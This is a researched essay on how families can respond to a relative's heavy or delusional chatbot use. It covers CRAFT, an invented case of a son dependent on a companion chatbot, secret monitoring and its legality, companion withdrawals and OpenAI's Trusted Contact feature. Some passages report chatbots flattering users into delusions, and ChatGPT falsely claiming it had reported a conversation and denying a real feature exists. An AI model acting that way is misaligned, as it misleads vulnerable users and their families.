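Relatives on a CRAFT course can tell the person about it or keep it secret. In *Potential factors affecting the impact of community reinforcement and family training*, Hellum, Bilberg and colleagues (2024) looked for predictors of success in the Danish data. The type of relationship, the amount of contact and the relative's own drinking made no clear difference. But drinkers were more likely to enter treatment if their relative had told them about seeking help, with an odds ratio of 2.29. If 25% of uninformed drinkers entered treatment, that ratio would mean about 43% of informed drinkers did.

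Openness could have this effect because a husband who learns that his wife is getting help may realise how serious she is, and the two can then discuss the drinking more freely. She may also feel more committed to the plan once she has told him.

The finding doesn't prove any of this, because the relatives decided for themselves whether to tell the drinker. Couples who can talk about a drinking problem may already trust each other more, and the trust itself could lead to treatment. A wife who says nothing may be afraid of her husband or close to leaving him. The finding could also be due to chance, since the researchers tested four factors and many relatives had dropped out. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how many had told the drinker, with 57% in the text and 43% in a table.

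Relatives often seek help in secret. Hellum, Bilberg and colleagues (2021) interviewed 11 women for *How concerned significant others experience Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT)*, and only a few had told the drinker beforehand that they were going to seek help. The Danish data don't show that secrecy works better, and a plan that affects someone's life is easier to defend if that person knows about it. A woman who might be in danger if her partner found out should keep it to herself.

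### From drinking to chatbots

No trial of CRAFT with the families of chatbot users appears to have been published, and its success with drinkers doesn't show that it would work for chatbot use. Families should ask anyone who offers it for this purpose whether such evidence now exists, and the provider should be able to answer.

Some studies cover problems closer to chatbot use than alcohol is. *Randomized Controlled Evaluation of a Group-Based Training for Parents of Adolescents* reports on 76 parents whose children had problems with gaming or social networks. Some parents attended six training sessions over eight weeks, while the rest waited for the training. According to the parents, their children's internet problems eased, and gaming problems eased among those at risk but not among those with the most serious problems. Parents who have just finished a course may be inclined to see progress,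 so their reports are weak evidence.

Researchers have also adapted CRAFT for the families of people who hardly leave home for six months or more, a condition known in Japan as hikikomori. *3-day intervention program for family members of hikikomori sufferers* describes a pilot randomised trial of a course that combines CRAFT with mental health first aid. The trial followed promising studies that had no comparison group.

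Building up a rival source of reward could plausibly help chatbot users too. Namvarpour and Brofsky (2025) studied teenagers' accounts of overusing companion chatbots. The teenagers commonly stopped when they recognised the harm, became more involved in offline life or ran into new restrictions on the platform. These accounts can't establish whether greater involvement offline caused the teenagers to stop or became possible because they had stopped.

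A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) argues that drugs and chatbots create similar patterns of dependence. One difference that matters for CRAFT is that chatbot use can be harder to notice. A wife can usually tell when her husband is drunk, but if he is talking to a chatbot, he may look as if he is texting a friend. Archer and colleagues suggest that gambling is also hard to detect, which makes it difficult for relatives to reward the right behaviour at the right time.

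Withdrawing company is also riskier with chatbot use than with drinking. If a wife leaves the room when her husband drinks, he loses company that alcohol doesn't replace. If he is using a companion chatbot instead, he can keep talking to it after she leaves, and her absence may make it more attractive. Relatives of chatbot users should therefore rely much more on adding rewards than on taking them away.

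CRAFT also relies on the person being able to weigh the consequences of the behaviour. Someone with a fixed false belief may see a lost job as persecution, and someone who is manic may not care about losing it. The method suits dependence better than delusions or mania, and it is far too slow for an emergency.

### A son who talks to a chatbot all evening

In this invented example, Owen is 21, lives at home with his mother, Claire, and works in a warehouse. He talks to a companion chatbot from dinner until the early hours, has stopped seeing his friends and has twice tried to cut down. He knows that the chatbot is a program, so this looks like dependence without a false belief.

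Claire tells Owen that she is worried, wants to stop nagging and will note what happens each evening for a week. She records only what anyone in the house would notice and doesn't read his chats. Owen may behave differently because he knows about the log, but a secret diary of an adult's movements would be surveillance.

| Evening | What came before | Time on the chatbot | What came after |
|---|---|---|---|
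| Monday | His manager shouted at him | 7 p.m. to 1 a.m. | Late for work |
| Tuesday | Claire told him off for being late | 6.30 p.m. to 2 a.m. | Overslept; Claire rang work to say he was ill |
| Wednesday | His cousin Sam came round to fix a bike with him | 10 p.m. to 11.30 p.m. | Up on time |
| Thursday | Claire was out | 7 p.m. to midnight | Tired, but on time |
| Friday | He saw photos of old friends at a party | 7 p.m. to 3 a.m. | Slept until noon |
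| Saturday | Sam came back to finish the bike | 10.30 p.m. to midnight | Cheerful at breakfast |
| Sunday | Claire asked if he was going to spend all night "with that thing" | 7 p.m. to 1 a.m. | Late for work |

Owen used the chatbot least when Sam was there and most after someone criticised him or he felt left out. He may be looking for company that doesn't judge him. Seven evenings are too few to be sure, so Claire asks him whether she is right. He might instead say that he is practising how to talk to people, a use that Psychiatric Times (2026) suggests for people with social anxiety or autism. In that case, he might prefer a small club or a class to an evening with his cousin.

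The log also includes Claire's own actions. Two of the long evenings followed remarks she made, and her call to the warehouse meant Owen didn't have to explain himself.

If Owen agrees that he misses company, they choose one alternative. Sam will come every Thursday, when Owen would otherwise be alone, and the two of them will start on another bike. Claire offers to pay for the parts. She doesn't suggest an evening class she has always wanted him to take, because the alternative has to be something he enjoys. She still eats with him every night, whether or not he has been on the chatbot.

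She tells him she won't ring his work again, and keeps to it. A warning from his manager might make him think about his sleep. But she should be more willing to step in if he could lose his job and couldn't easily find another, because he'll learn little from a consequence he can't recover from. If he talks about suicide, she should drop the plan and get help.

A few weeks later, Owen says he is exhausted and has missed a friend's birthday. Claire has already found a therapist who works with loneliness and poor sleep and can see him that week. She says, "You sound fed up with being this tired. There's someone who could see you on Thursday afternoon, and I can drive you. Would you like to go?" If he says no, she tells him the offer stands and doesn't raise it again the next day.

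Claire has to look for help with loneliness and sleep because there is no standard treatment for chatbot dependence. This seriously limits CRAFT here, since the method's main purpose is to get someone into treatment. A lack of services may also have contributed to the low rates among gamblers.

After three months, Claire could ask Owen if she may keep the log for another week. If he is sleeping and seeing Sam, it may not matter that he still talks to the chatbot. If nothing has changed, she may need more time. Among the Danish relatives who had been offered sessions and replied, more than half were still waiting for the drinker to enter treatment after six months. Claire should also have used some of those Thursday evenings for herself.

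### Whether planned rewards are manipulation

CRAFT is based on operant conditioning, the use of rewards and penalties to change behaviour, which psychologists studied largely in animals. Owen could reasonably object to his mother training him like a dog. Claire could reply that her telling-off was already influencing him, since it sent him straight upstairs, and that planning her responses is better than reacting in anger. That is a fair answer, but con artists also plan their responses carefully, so planning alone can't make the influence acceptable.

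As with other kinds of interference, it matters a lot whether Owen knows about the plan. The wife in Meyers and colleagues' example announces her plan at breakfast, so her husband can consider it, argue with it or decide that he would rather drink. But Meyers and colleagues also allow relatives not to disclose such a plan in some cases. If the wife stopped joining her husband and gave a false reason, she would be influencing him in a way he couldn't recognize or respond to.

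Claire can ask herself whether explaining what she is doing would spoil it. Telling Owen "I'm paying for the parts because I'd like you to see more of Sam" wouldn't, but admitting that she had asked Sam to pretend the visits were his own idea would. She needn't announce every kindness, but she should answer honestly if Owen asks about one. A relative who fears violence may leave the room without explaining why, because she is protecting herself.

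Even an open plan can be unfair if it makes the wrong things conditional. Claire may decide how to spend her evenings and whether to buy bicycle parts. If she made Owen's dinner, his home or her affection depend on his staying off the chatbot, she would be threatening to take away things he reasonably counts on. He would also find it hard to refuse, because he may not be able to afford to live elsewhere.

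Similarly, Claire should praise Owen only when she is actually pleased. If she praises him only because a course told her to, she is flattering him to change his behaviour, and flattery is part of what drew him to the chatbot.

Planned rewards are easiest to defend when they help someone do what they already want to do. Owen has tried to cut down, so Thursdays with Sam support his own decision. The widower who enjoys his evenings with a chatbot girlfriend has made no such decision. His daughter can visit him more often because she likes his company, but if she offered more visits only if he gave up the chatbot, she would be using his loneliness to get her way.

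## Reading chats, changing settings and cutting off access

Claire's plan for Owen could take months, and some relatives are too frightened to wait. They may open the person's account while he is asleep, or block the service. No survey appears to have counted how many relatives do this or how often the person finds out, so the third column of the table is based on how phones and chatbots usually work.

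| Measure | What it could achieve | How the person may find out | A version they could agree to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading chats in secret | Reveals a plan for suicide or violence, or dangerous advice | A sign-in alert, or a remark that only a reader of the chats could make | Reading one conversation together |
| Installing monitoring software | Gives a continuous record of use | A security scan, or an unfamiliar app | A weekly screen-time report that they choose to share |
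| Rewriting the chatbot's instructions or memory | May make replies less flattering | The replies change overnight, and the settings page shows the new text | Writing new instructions together |
| Blocking the service | Interrupts a long session | Immediately | A midnight cut-off that they can lift |
| Deleting the account | Removes the stored conversations and memories | Immediately | Saving what they want to keep, then deleting the account themselves |
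| Making money or housing conditional on stopping | Gives them a strong reason to stop, or to appear to | The relative tells them | A shared budget for subscriptions |

### Reading chats and installing monitoring software

A mother who reads her son's chats may learn within minutes that he has been asking about ways to kill himself, which she might never have guessed from his behaviour. But she could also mistake a short story for a suicide plan, or read one alarming message and miss a later one where he changed his mind.

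When a mother secretly reads her son's chats, he loses the privacy of thoughts he may never have told anyone, including complaints about her. His friends also lose some privacy if he has discussed their troubles with the chatbot. She can't mention what she has learned without admitting how she learned it. If he finds out on his own, he may stop confiding in her and set up an account she doesn't know about.

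Secret reading is easiest to defend when there are real signs of danger, he won't answer direct questions, and she reads only enough to find out whether he is safe. She should tell him afterwards. Often she won't need to read anything. If she already has good reason to think he may kill himself tonight, she can call for help straight away.

Monitoring software is much harder to justify. It may copy the messages he sends his doctor and track where he goes, and it keeps running after the original worry has passed. Companies that sell it have also had data breaches, so strangers could see what it recorded.

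Reading a transcript together gives a relative some of the same information. Marcus, who believes that a spirit speaks through his chatbot, already reads its messages aloud to his partner, Nora. She could ask him to choose a conversation for them to read from start to finish, with either of them free to stop. He might choose one that makes the spirit look wise, but Nora would still see how the chatbot responds when he expresses doubt.

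### Changing the chatbot's instructions

Many chatbots follow standing instructions that the user writes on a settings page, and some store notes about the user. Nora could open Marcus's account one night, tell the chatbot never to speak as a spirit and delete its notes about his mission. Its replies might then be more sober, although old conversations could still affect them. No trial appears to have tested such changes on people in a delusional spiral.

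Nora would be deceiving Marcus even if all the chatbot's new replies were true. He would think he was getting advice from the same chatbot as before, when she had secretly written some of its instructions. If he found out, he would have good reason to wonder what else she had changed.

The change could also strengthen his belief. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examines how people on five Reddit forums described losing an AI companion, based on a close reading of about 800 posts. Some users thought the company had trapped or silenced a companion that was still intact underneath. They tended to keep trying to rescue it by looking for ways around the restrictions or moving their chat histories to another service. Marcus could easily come to think Nora had silenced the spirit.

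They could instead write the instructions together. For a week, say, they could have the chatbot point out an idea's weaknesses before its strengths and not play a character. Marcus could change the instructions back whenever he liked, and comparing the replies from before and after the change might teach him something about where the spirit comes from.

### Entering an adult's account can be a crime

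A relative who knows someone's password still needs permission to use it. In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. Altering or deleting the data can be a more serious offence.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Stored Communications Act restrict access to other people's accounts, and the federal Wiretap Act covers software that intercepts messages as someone sends them. Relatives may be sued as well as prosecuted, and many states have their own laws.

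How these laws apply to chatbot conversations is less settled. Police may have little interest in a frightened mother who looked once, but she shouldn't assume that being a parent or paying for the phone makes looking legal. Some places excuse a crime that prevents imminent, serious harm, though parents who relied on that defence after deprogrammings could never be sure a jury would accept it. Anyone considering more than a single emergency check should ask a local lawyer first.

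### Blocking, deleting and setting conditions

Blocking a service for one night can be a reasonable response to an urgent problem. If Daniel, the engineer with the energy device, has barely slept for days, Ruth might switch off the home internet at midnight and tell him why. He can still use his phone's mobile data, so the block will probably work only if he is partly willing to stop. Even if it works, he will still need to see a doctor.

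Deleting the account is much worse because he usually can't undo it. He would lose his work along with the conversations, which a doctor might have wanted to see. A former OpenAI researcher used Allan Brooks's transcripts to establish what ChatGPT had told Brooks. If a relative had deleted them, Brooks would have had only his memory of a month in which he was badly confused.

A father who stops paying for his daughter's subscription is only deciding how to spend his own money, but telling her to give up the chatbot or move out is a threat. She may hide her use from him, or move out and have only the chatbot to talk to. He may also have no legal right to evict her without notice.

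### When a companion suddenly changes or disappears

No study seems to have followed people whose relatives took a companion chatbot away. The nearest evidence comes from cases where companies changed or withdrew their own products.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could see sexual content. In response, the company removed erotic roleplay worldwide without warning users. People whose companions had flirted with them the day before now got the reply "let's change the subject".

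De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika forums on Reddit before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141 and stayed unusually common for nearly a month. Posts that mentioned a mental health problem rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). This is a marked increase, but the share stayed below 1%, and upset users had more reason to post than contented ones. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison can't establish what caused the rise.

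They also ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. About half imagined that it made their companion cold, and the rest that it changed nothing. Those who imagined a cold companion rated how much they would mourn at about 51 on a 100-point scale, or 39 if the company let them restore the old version. Imagined grief is weak evidence about real grief, but the result is some reason to prefer measures that the person can reverse.

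OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, restored it after users protested, and retired it on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days around the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks.

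These posts came from only 381 accounts, all using the protest's hashtag, so the percentages don't describe ChatGPT users in general. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found attachment in 38.2% of English posts and 78.4% of Japanese ones after the same withdrawal. The figure evidently depends heavily on whose posts researchers collect and what they count as attachment.

People were also angry at losing the choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. Lai concluded that forcing the decision on users helped turn their private complaints into a protest about their rights. A relative who removes a chatbot might provoke the same anger, even in someone who had been growing tired of it.

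The broadest study, *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), identified 30 occasions when a company changed, restricted or closed a chatbot that people used for companionship. For 19 of these, it could compare Reddit posts and comments from the 90 days before the change with those from the two weeks after, about 7.1 million in all. It used three unrelated forums to account for changes in mood across Reddit.

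After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts by about 11%. The estimate for suicidal thoughts was less certain, and its range of plausible values just included no increase. The odds of suicidal expression were about 46% higher after changes that took away something people relied on to maintain the relationship than after milder changes. Loneliness rose more when companies offered no practical help, such as a way to save old conversations. Some of the distress faded within two weeks.

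Software classified these posts, and nobody examined the people who wrote them. Do and colleagues also generally included a change only if users had reacted badly to it or had lost access to the companion altogether. The study therefore probably overstates how much distress an ordinary update causes.

When a relative removes the chatbot, the person might suffer less than if the company had shut it down, because the product still exists and they can open a new account. But they might suffer more, because someone they live with did it and they have no forum of people who lost the same thing on the same day. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (Kelly, Moore and colleagues, 2026) suggests that sudden loss may be especially risky for people with delusional attachments, but it proposes ideas for others to test and has no data on this point.

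Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that people who ended the relationship themselves seemed to move on more easily. One had set rules against going back, sending one last message or looking for a replacement character, and said that not struggling alone mattered most. Those who choose to stop may already be readier than others, so the comparison doesn't prove that choosing makes the loss easier. It still gives relatives a good reason to help with an ending the person wants before imposing one.

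If relatives have to cut off access in an emergency, they should reduce the shock by telling the person what they have done and when they will review it, saving the conversations without reading them, and making sure someone stays with the person that night. Where there is time, Kelly and colleagues recommend tapering, which might mean an hour less each evening.

### Gambling bans that a family can request

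Relatives in Singapore can apply to an official body, the National Council on Problem Gambling (NCPG), to have an adult banned from gambling. Spouses, parents, children and siblings could apply when the scheme began, according to theAsianparent.

The applicant must show that the person's gambling has caused serious harm to the family. According to MSF's *Apply Family Exclusion Order*, a page from Singapore's social affairs ministry, an order covers the country's two casinos, jackpot machine rooms at private clubs, and online betting with Singapore Pools, the national lottery and betting operator. If further harm is imminent, the council can make a provisional order before it decides the case.

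Under the procedure in NCPG's *Apply Family Exclusion Order*, staff contact the applicant within three working days, and a committee usually holds a hearing about two weeks after the application. The gambler receives a summons and can consent or object. If he objects but doesn't attend, the committee may decide without him. According to Legal Wires, he can then apply to have the order set aside, and anyone who wants to change or end an order later needs the council's permission to apply. Families can also request a limit on casino visits, which is less severe than a ban.

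This procedure gives the gambler safeguards that are missing when a brother acts alone with a password. The family must produce evidence, such as a police report about harassment or notes from a loan shark, and people outside the family judge it. Because the test is harm to the family, the procedure also fits Mill's harm principle better than a ban for the gambler's own good would.

There is much less evidence about whether the orders work, and no trial appears to have compared gamblers under family orders with similar people whose relatives never applied. Manap (2022), in *COS 2022*, told Singapore's parliament about a woman under both a family order and a ban she had requested herself, who kept spending thousands of dollars with Singapore Pools. Manap wanted the bans to cover its betting outlets, but the minister had warned that this might drive more gambling underground. The case shows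 that a determined gambler can keep betting where an order doesn't apply, though one case can't show how often the orders fail.

### Why a chatbot ban would be easy to evade

A similar scheme for chatbots would need a legal definition of serious harm and an independent panel to hear both sides. Orders would have to expire unless the panel renewed them. Every chatbot company would also have to check its users against a list of banned people, so every user would have to prove who they were.

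Even then, the person could switch to another chatbot. Singapore has only two casinos, and a casino can check identity at the door. By contrast, Do and colleagues found 79 apps on Google's app store with at least a million downloads each that people could use for companionship. People can also run some chatbots on their own computers, where no company could enforce a ban.

Users have readily replaced chatbots that were changed or withdrawn. PC Gamer (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, people with AI partners advised one another on switching to other companies' models, most often Anthropic's Claude. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that others built their own versions. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies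 of people whose companions had changed or disappeared, describes users who exported their chats to recreate a companion on another service.

An imperfect barrier can help. Someone who keeps breaking a promise to stop at midnight may be glad that reopening the chatbot takes ten minutes, which is a good argument for letting people ban themselves. The argument for banning someone at their family's request is much weaker. A gambler can live a full life without casinos, but a translator banned from using chatbots could lose her job, and the ban would restrict what she can read and ask. A ban would also do little to stop someone who is convinced that the chatbot needs rescuing.

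### The same tools in the hands of a controlling partner

A husband who reads his wife's chats every night may say he is worried about her, but he may also be checking whether she plans to leave him. In *AI's Next Safety Test*, D'Rosario (2025) warns that if someone living with domestic violence asks a chatbot how to leave safely, the exchange stays in a sidebar where anyone sharing the device could find it. D'Rosario wants chatbots to have a quick-exit button, which many domestic violence websites already provide.

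Such a husband could use any of the measures in the table against his wife. Monitoring software would show him where she goes. He could rewrite the chatbot's instructions so that it urged her to stay and questioned her memory of arguments. Blocking it might cut her off from the only adviser she could consult in private. He could also tell friends she was "obsessed with that chatbot", and they might believe him, because an isolated and frightened woman may well spend hours talking to it.

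In England and Wales, repeatedly controlling or coercing a partner or close relative can be a crime if it has a serious effect on them. The Serious Crime Act 2015 allows a defence for someone who believed they were acting in the other person's best interests, but only if their behaviour was also reasonable in all the circumstances and didn't make the other person fear violence. Good intentions shouldn't be enough to justify controlling behaviour ethically within a family either.

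Relatives can test their own plans, and friends can test what a worried partner tells them, by asking:

- What specific harm would this prevent, and does anyone outside the household also see the danger?
- Has the person been told? If not, would telling them create a danger, or only an argument?
- Does the measure deal only with that harm, or does it also expose their friendships, movements and money?
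- Can they still speak privately to a friend, a doctor or a lawyer?
- On what date does it end, and can the person challenge it before then?
- Are they afraid of the relative?

If the person is afraid, others should treat the measure as possible abuse, however worried the relative sounds. Ruth's midnight switch-off passes most of these tests because Daniel knows about it, it ends in the morning, and he can still phone anyone. The husband who reads his wife's chats fails nearly all of them.

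Someone who thinks a partner is reading their chats should be careful about suddenly changing passwords or removing software, because the partner may notice and become more dangerous. It is safer to contact a domestic violence service first, using a phone or computer the partner has never handled.

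## Trusted contacts that adults choose in advance

Relatives who secretly read someone's chats are often trying to find out whether that person is safe. Adults can reduce the need for this by deciding, while they are well, who should hear about a crisis. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users a feature for this called Trusted Contact. The user names one adult, and the company may notify that person if the user seems to be at serious risk of suicide.

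heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* explains that the feature gives adults something similar to an existing alert for parents of teenagers, which OpenAI introduced after the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company.

### From nomination to notice

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the company's later help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, set out the steps:

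1. The user enters another adult's name and email address on the settings page, and preferably a phone number too.
2. That person receives an invitation that explains the role. The feature starts working only if they accept within a week.
3. Software monitors the user's conversations for signs of a serious suicide risk.
4. If the software finds such signs, ChatGPT warns the user that the contact may hear about it and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
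5. Trained staff review the conversation, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short notice by email, text message, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app.

The notice names the user and tells the contact that suicide came up in a worrying way. It doesn't include any of the conversation, so the contact has to find out the rest by asking. The contact doesn't need a ChatGPT account.

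The launch announcement mentioned self-harm, but by August 2026 the help page mentioned only suicide. Someone who injures themselves without wanting to die therefore can't be sure whether their contact would hear about it.

Users can remove their contact at any time. According to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, the contact then gets a brief message about the removal. Users also have to remove and re-invite a contact to update an email address, so the message may only reflect a change of address.

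Leaving is slower for the contact. OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* tells contacts who have already accepted to write to customer support, which may take up to a week to remove them. A person who declines an invitation can't get another from the same user, so a friend who is unsure should talk to the user before declining.

### Why advance consent changes the argument

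When a woman names her brother as her trusted contact, she tells him that she wants him to know about a crisis. Without that, if he read her chats because he thought she would want him to, he would be guessing. Her advance consent answers much of the objection to paternalism, because he is carrying out a decision she made about her own life. It also establishes that he is entitled to act, which is otherwise hard for an outsider to show. Because she agreed when she could still have refused, he isn't relying on the hope that she will thank him later.

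Advance consent is already common elsewhere. A psychiatric advance directive lets someone who is well state what treatment they would want in a later mental health crisis and appoint a person to make decisions for them. A 2018 Financial Industry Regulatory Authority rule requires American brokers to make a reasonable effort to get the name of a trusted contact from each individual client. Clients can refuse and still open an account.

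| Arrangement | What triggers it | What the named person can do | Can the user, patient or client cancel it in a crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Trusted Contact | Reviewers think there may be a serious suicide risk | Check in, knowing only that suicide came up | Yes |
| Psychiatric advance directive | The patient can no longer make treatment decisions | Make those decisions, if the directive appoints them | It depends on the local law |
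| Broker's trusted contact | The broker suspects financial exploitation or can't reach the client | Answer the broker's questions, with no power over the money | Yes |

Trusted Contact gives the named person the least information and no authority. A man who names his wife hasn't agreed to let her read his chats or take his phone. She needs a separate justification to do either.

Consent also has to be free and informed. If a mother tells her son he must name her as his contact to stay in the house, his agreement means little. A relative can suggest the feature and explain how it works, but should leave the choice of contact to the user.

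### Cancelling during the crisis

Suppose a woman names her sister as her trusted contact in March. In October, she becomes suicidal, sees a warning that her sister may be notified, and removes her as a contact. OpenAI allows this, but doesn't explain in its help pages whether removing a contact during the review would stop the notification.

The case for holding her to her earlier choice is that she made it for exactly this situation. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Feinberg's standard also supports the earlier choice, since one made in despair may not be voluntary enough to replace one she made calmly.

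But nobody at OpenAI can tell from a chat whether she has lost the capacity to decide. She may have a good reason for removing her sister, who might have told the whole family about a previous notice. A rule that ignored cancellations would also stop people from removing a contact they had come to fear.

Washington State sensibly lets people decide, when they write a psychiatric directive, whether they will be able to revoke it while they lack capacity. A chatbot company could similarly let users choose a delay, such as 24 hours, before removing a trusted contact takes effect. Immediate removal should remain the default because some contacts may be abusive.

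In the meantime, the removal message gives the sister a small clue. She could ring and say, "I saw I'm not your contact any more, which is fine. How are you?" If she has other reasons to think her sister's life is in danger, she can still act, but she has to justify it as an emergency intervention rather than rely on the earlier consent.

### Delusion, mania and dependence

Trusted Contact wouldn't help Ruth, whose husband, Daniel, believes he and a chatbot have found a new source of energy. He could go without sleep for four days and empty their savings account, but the feature wouldn't alert her unless he wrote about suicide. It also doesn't cover dependence or threats to other people.

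OpenAI already has tools that can detect some of these problems, as Adler showed with Allan Brooks's transcripts. But a notice about a delusion would be harder to get right than one about suicide. Reviewers would have to distinguish a delusion from an unusual religious belief, a novel or a bold business plan. The notice might also convince the user that the contact was part of a conspiracy. If companies offer such notices, users should have to opt in to them separately.

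Families can also do this without waiting for a company. Once Daniel is sleeping and thinking clearly again, he and Ruth could write their own agreement. It might let her phone his doctor if he sleeps less than four hours a night for three nights in a row, but not read his chats. He could require a week's notice to cancel it, and they could review it every six months. The agreement would have no legal force, and Daniel might resent it when Ruth acted on it. But she could then remind him of his own words, which he may accept more easily than her opinion.

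The feature works only on personal accounts, so a student who confides in ChatGPT through a university account isn't covered. Each account can have only one contact, who may be asleep or on a plane when the notice arrives.

### What NPR found

NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) describes an informal test of Trusted Contact in September, four months after its launch. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a message from ChatGPT about the feature. A producer then opened a new account, and ChatGPT didn't mention it during setup. When she asked about the feature, ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app, and acknowledged that it existed only after the reporter corrected it.

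A handful of journalists can't show what most users see. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who types about suicidal thoughts and serious distress. She said the feature didn't yet work in voice conversations, but that the company was working on this. She described adoption as good but gave no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how many users have a trusted contact.

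The producer's exchange is also a reason not to ask the chatbot whether a trusted contact is set up. ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that it had reported his conversation to OpenAI, and it could also tell a desperate person that it had alerted their sister. The user can check the settings page instead, and the contact should have a record of the invitation.

### Clinicians' views

Arthur Evans, who heads the American Psychological Association, said in OpenAI's announcement that choosing someone in advance can make it easier to reach out later, and that social connection protects people in distress. His association worked with OpenAI on the feature. Georgia Tech professor Munmun De Choudhury, who sits on a council that advises the company, praised the feature in the same announcement. Their reasons are plausible, but neither is an independent reviewer.

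The specialists NPR interviewed were more cautious. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. Brokers already ask for a trusted contact when a client opens an account.

Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, tried the setup and found it simple, though she thought it might be harder for someone who was very upset. She and her colleagues had held focus groups with people who had survived suicide attempts or were struggling with suicidal thoughts. Participants said they would like to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. This is the best evidence that the feature's intended users want it, but the participants were already in peer support groups and knew how much other people could help.

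Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was less sure about people who have never told anyone. People seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them, so they may ignore a chatbot's suggestion to name a friend. She added that a chatbot can't replace a trained clinician who helps a patient work out whom to choose. Still, she thought the feature offered another chance of human support.

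No published trial appears to show whether Trusted Contact prevents suicides or suicide attempts. A fair test would be difficult, because people who sign up may already be more willing to accept help than those who don't.

### How many alerts would be wrong

OpenAI doesn't publish how often its software misses a person in danger or flags someone who is safe. To see why both rates matter, suppose a million people have a trusted contact and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. OpenAI has estimated that rate for ChatGPT users in general.

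Suppose also that the software catches 90% of these people. It will flag 1,350 of them and miss 150. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 998,500 users, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms. At 1%, it will produce about 10,000, and only about 12% of its flags will be right.

The last three rows of the table add human reviewers, who in this example approve 90% of correct flags and 5% of wrong ones.

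| In one week | 0.1% wrongly flagged | 1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Wrong flags | About 1,000 | About 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 57% | 12% |
| Flags to review per hour, day and night | 14 | 67 |
| Correct notices sent | 1,215 | 1,215 |
| Wrong notices sent | About 50 | About 500 |
| Share of notices that are right | 96% | 71% |

Good reviewers can therefore make a mediocre detector usable, but they also miss some real cases. In both columns, 285 of the 1,500 people showing explicit signs trigger no notice because the software or a reviewer misses them, so a contact who hears nothing can't assume that all is well.

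Review also takes a lot of work. If each case took ten minutes, the flags in the first column would need about 10 full-time reviewers and those in the second about 47. To finish reviews within an hour, the company would need still more people to cover nights and surges. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at the company that can't keep up with disturbing messages. That group may not review Trusted Contact cases, but whoever does would face the same problem.

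ChatGPT warns the user before reviewers see the case, so reviewers can't undo any harm the warning does. In the second column, about 10,000 people who were never in danger would be warned that a friend might soon hear they were suicidal. Most would probably ignore the warning, but a novelist who got it every week might remove their trusted contact.

The result also depends on who signs up. If people at risk were four times as common among enrolled users, the share of correct flags in the second column would rise from 12% to about 35%. The real detector could be much better or worse than this one. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of failures in the related system for teenagers.

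The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. A notice to a trusted contact can be worth sending even if such notices are often wrong, because an unnecessary phone call from a friend is a minor problem compared with the benefit of reaching someone in danger. Sending police to someone's door would require much stronger evidence.

### Choosing the wrong person

A controlling husband could press his wife to name him, or use her unlocked phone to name himself. He would then be the only trusted contact her account allows. If she later wrote about suicide, he would learn of it and could use it against her in a custody dispute. If she removed him, he would get a message about that too, perhaps just as she was preparing to leave. She should speak to a domestic violence service before removing him, as she should before changing a password.

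As a partial safeguard, an American broker that puts a client's withdrawal on hold because it suspects exploitation doesn't have to tell the trusted contact if it reasonably believes that person is involved. OpenAI's help pages describe no similar exception, although a reviewer might read in the conversation that the user is afraid of the contact. The company could add such an exception without telling the contact anything.

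A well-chosen contact can also become unsuitable. Marcus might have named his partner, Nora, a year before he came to believe that a spirit was speaking to him through the chatbot. If he now thinks she wants to silence the spirit, a warning that ChatGPT may notify her could frighten him. An old friend who hasn't argued with him about the spirit might be a better person to call him.

### What it asks of the contact

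A contact may wake up to a message, sent four hours earlier, saying that a friend has talked about suicide. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* assures contacts that they aren't responsible for the person's safety, which is fair but may not comfort someone who slept through the message.

The user should ask the person before sending the invitation. The user and the contact can agree on how the contact will get in touch and who else to call if the contact is away. A friend who is struggling with depression may be willing to help but unable to cope, and should feel free to refuse. Each account allows only one contact, so the user will have to arrange a backup privately.

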